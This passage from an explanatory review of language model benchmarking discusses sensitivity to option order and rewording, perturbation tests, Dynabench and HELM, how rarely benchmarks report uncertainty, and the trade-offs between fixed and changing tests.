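The largest changes came from always putting the correct option in the same position. When it was always second, the chat version of Llama 2 7B rose from tenth place to second, the eight-place shift that the researchers highlight. Their detailed results show that when the correct option was always first, the base version of Llama 2 7B rose even further, from last place to first, as its accuracy increased from 41.8% to 66.4%. This result reveals a strong preference for "A", but a system that answered "A" to everything would score 100% on that version of the test,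 and no real leaderboard would arrange its questions that way.

Shuffling the options is a fairer test. The researchers tried it on three subjects, after checking that no option referred to another by its position. The model Yi-6B fell from third place to ninth, and 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order, giving a Kendall's τ of 0.56. This probably overstates the problem. The three subjects have only about 300 questions in total, so chance could move each score by about five points, and ten of the 11 models started within 13 points of each other.

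Other changes, such as leaving out the name of the subject or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", left the ranking almost the same.

These are changes of format, so the results are weak evidence about any linguistic axis. The models also date from 2023 and are far behind current ones. But the results help explain why organisers are reluctant to alter a test. If replacing the letters A to D with other symbols can change the models' ranking, an organiser who also rewords the questions will have trouble showing that the wording caused the new ranking. Developers who run their own tests could also pick a format that favours their own models, though Alzahrani and colleagues did not investigate whether any do.

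### What a better benchmark would need

Bowman and Dahl argue that a benchmark should meet four conditions:

- A better score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task.
- The labels should be correct and unambiguous.
- The test should have enough items to detect any difference that matters.
- The test should discourage systems with harmful social biases.

The first condition, which is the most relevant to perturbation, requires a test to cover the full range of words and constructions that people use for the task and to be free of shallow cues. A clear improvement on such a test would carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task, including a reworded one, so separate perturbation studies would add little. Bowman and Dahl believe that no current benchmark for a broad and difficult language task meets all four conditions.

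One popular response was to build tests from items that existing models get wrong, as Nie and colleagues did for the inference dataset ANLI. Bowman and Dahl doubt that this helps, because it can reward a system for differing from those models even if it is no better.

Suppose an old model gets 800 of 1,000 candidate items right, and the test consists of the 200 it got wrong. The old model scores zero on this test by design. A new model also gets 800 of the 1,000 right, but its errors are unrelated to the old model's. About 40 of its 200 errors will be in the test, so it scores about 80%. The leaderboard shows a large advance, although the two models are equally accurate on the full 1,000 items.

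The method also removes the kinds of examples the old model already got right. If that model handled the passive voice well, the test will contain few passives, and a new model that handles them badly won't lose many points.

Planned perturbations largely avoid both problems because they don't depend on any system's answers. Bowman and Dahl consider contrast sets promising because experts can use them to fill gaps in crowdsourced datasets. They are more cautious about tests that experts write from scratch, because experts tend to concentrate on phenomena that linguists already study. Such tests are useful for diagnosing a particular weakness but less useful for setting a whole field's priorities.

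### Dynabench and HELM

Two large projects tried to make public evaluation less dependent on a single fixed score. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced a website where people write new test items over several rounds while interacting with a current model, so that the test changes as models improve. Bowman and Dahl criticise this approach.

Later that year, *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service that addressed the incentive problem more directly. Developers upload their models, and the platform tests them for robustness, speed and memory use as well as accuracy, so developers can't leave out results they dislike. A further extension, *Dynatask* (2022), gave other researchers software to set up their own tasks.

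The second project, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), tested many models under the same conditions on 16 core scenarios, each pairing a task with a dataset. It ran label-preserving perturbations on 14 of them, leaving out two summarisation scenarios because the researchers doubted that the results would be valid. The edits were mild, such as common misspellings and changes in capitalisation, and much of the code came from NL-Augmenter, the collection of ready-made edits. HELM also included a version of the items with terms from African American English.

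The robustness score used a model's worst result across all versions of an item, so one failure cancelled its successes on the others. This is close to the consistency score defined earlier.

HELM used label-changing perturbations on only two of its 16 scenarios, the yes/no questions of BoolQ and the film reviews of IMDb. The researchers wanted more, but they had no general procedure for writing edits that change the right answer, so they used the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues had already made. On the other 14 scenarios, the labour required kept them from running the test that best exposes a system that ignores part of its input, even though they were willing to publish unflattering scores for every model they tested.

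Neither project replaced the simpler kind of ranking. Singh and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena as the de facto standard by 2025, and its main score comes entirely from votes. Arena is less vulnerable to rewording than a fixed test in one respect, because its prompts come from many people who phrase questions differently. But it doesn't compare a model's answers to two wordings of the same question, so it can't measure stability.

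### How rare the practice is

There appears to be no published count of how many benchmarks or model reports include scores under rewording. Two large reviews come close.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. It recommends that benchmarks include variations in wording, and notes that an exam for people would rarely ask the same question in several phrasings. It gives GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as an example of a benchmark that would benefit. But its main results don't show how many of the 445 already include such variations.

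*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, one of which is whether the creators address sensitivity to the input. The main results combine this criterion with 13 others into a design score, which averages 10.8 out of 15. A benchmark could score well on design without including any reworded items.

Both reviews do count how many benchmarks took a simpler precaution, accounting for uncertainty in their results. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the larger review used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. In the smaller one, 14 of the 24 neither ran a model more than once nor reported any uncertainty. Calculating a margin of error takes minutes and doesn't lower anyone's score. If most benchmark creators skip even that, probably few of them reword their items, though this is a guess rather than a count.

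Counting published scores would not settle the question of incentives, because readers cannot tell why a model report has no score under rewording. The developers may never have run the test, or they may have run it and disliked the result. The SuperGLUE example is informative because the test was compulsory, so readers could tell that the authors had a score and left it out.

### The case for fixed tests

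Researchers also have good reasons to keep a test unchanged, mainly so that they can compare models over time. If one model scored 80% on the original wording in 2023 and another scores 80% on a new wording in 2026, nobody can say which is better without running both on the same items, and by then the older model may no longer be available. Reuel and colleagues list this loss of comparability as the main disadvantage of tests that change. Fixed tests also take less work, since each new system needs only one run and nobody has to check new items.

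Once a reworded test is public, developers can also train on it or on similar material. Their systems may then learn only the quirks of the edits, as happened with Jia and Liang's misleading sentences. Similarly, when Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts similar to Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not apply to the leaderboard itself. The result still shows how much training on similar material can raise the score on a fixed test.

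Training of this kind is not always a problem. A model that learns from many paraphrases to give the same answer however a question is worded has gained the robustness the test was meant to measure. Training is harmful when the model learns the quirks of one set of edits, and only a test with different edits can distinguish the two cases.

Keeping the reworded items secret would help prevent training on them, but then outsiders couldn't check for faults like "ladder of necessities" for Maslow's "hierarchy of needs". *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on evaluators who hide part of their method. A compromise is to publish the editing rules and a sample of the items, and keep the rest private. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some items for any benchmark, to guard against training on the test.

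Most of these objections apply much less to adding a second score than to replacing a fixed test. The original wording would still allow comparison with older systems. If the organiser ran both versions on every system, no developer would look worse for being the only one to report the second score. Bowman and Dahl suggest going further and showing developers only a combined score, so that they can't publish the flattering part alone. They proposed this for bias tests, but it would also work for rewording.

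The organiser would then have to decide how much the reworded score should count. In the example of the two systems, if that score has weight w, between 0 and 1, System A's combined score is 90 − 12w and System B's is 88 − 3w, so B leads once w exceeds 2/9, or about 22%. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky would let each user choose the weights. Someone who always submits questions in a standard form could set w to zero and choose A, while a company whose customers write in many different ways would probably be better off with B.
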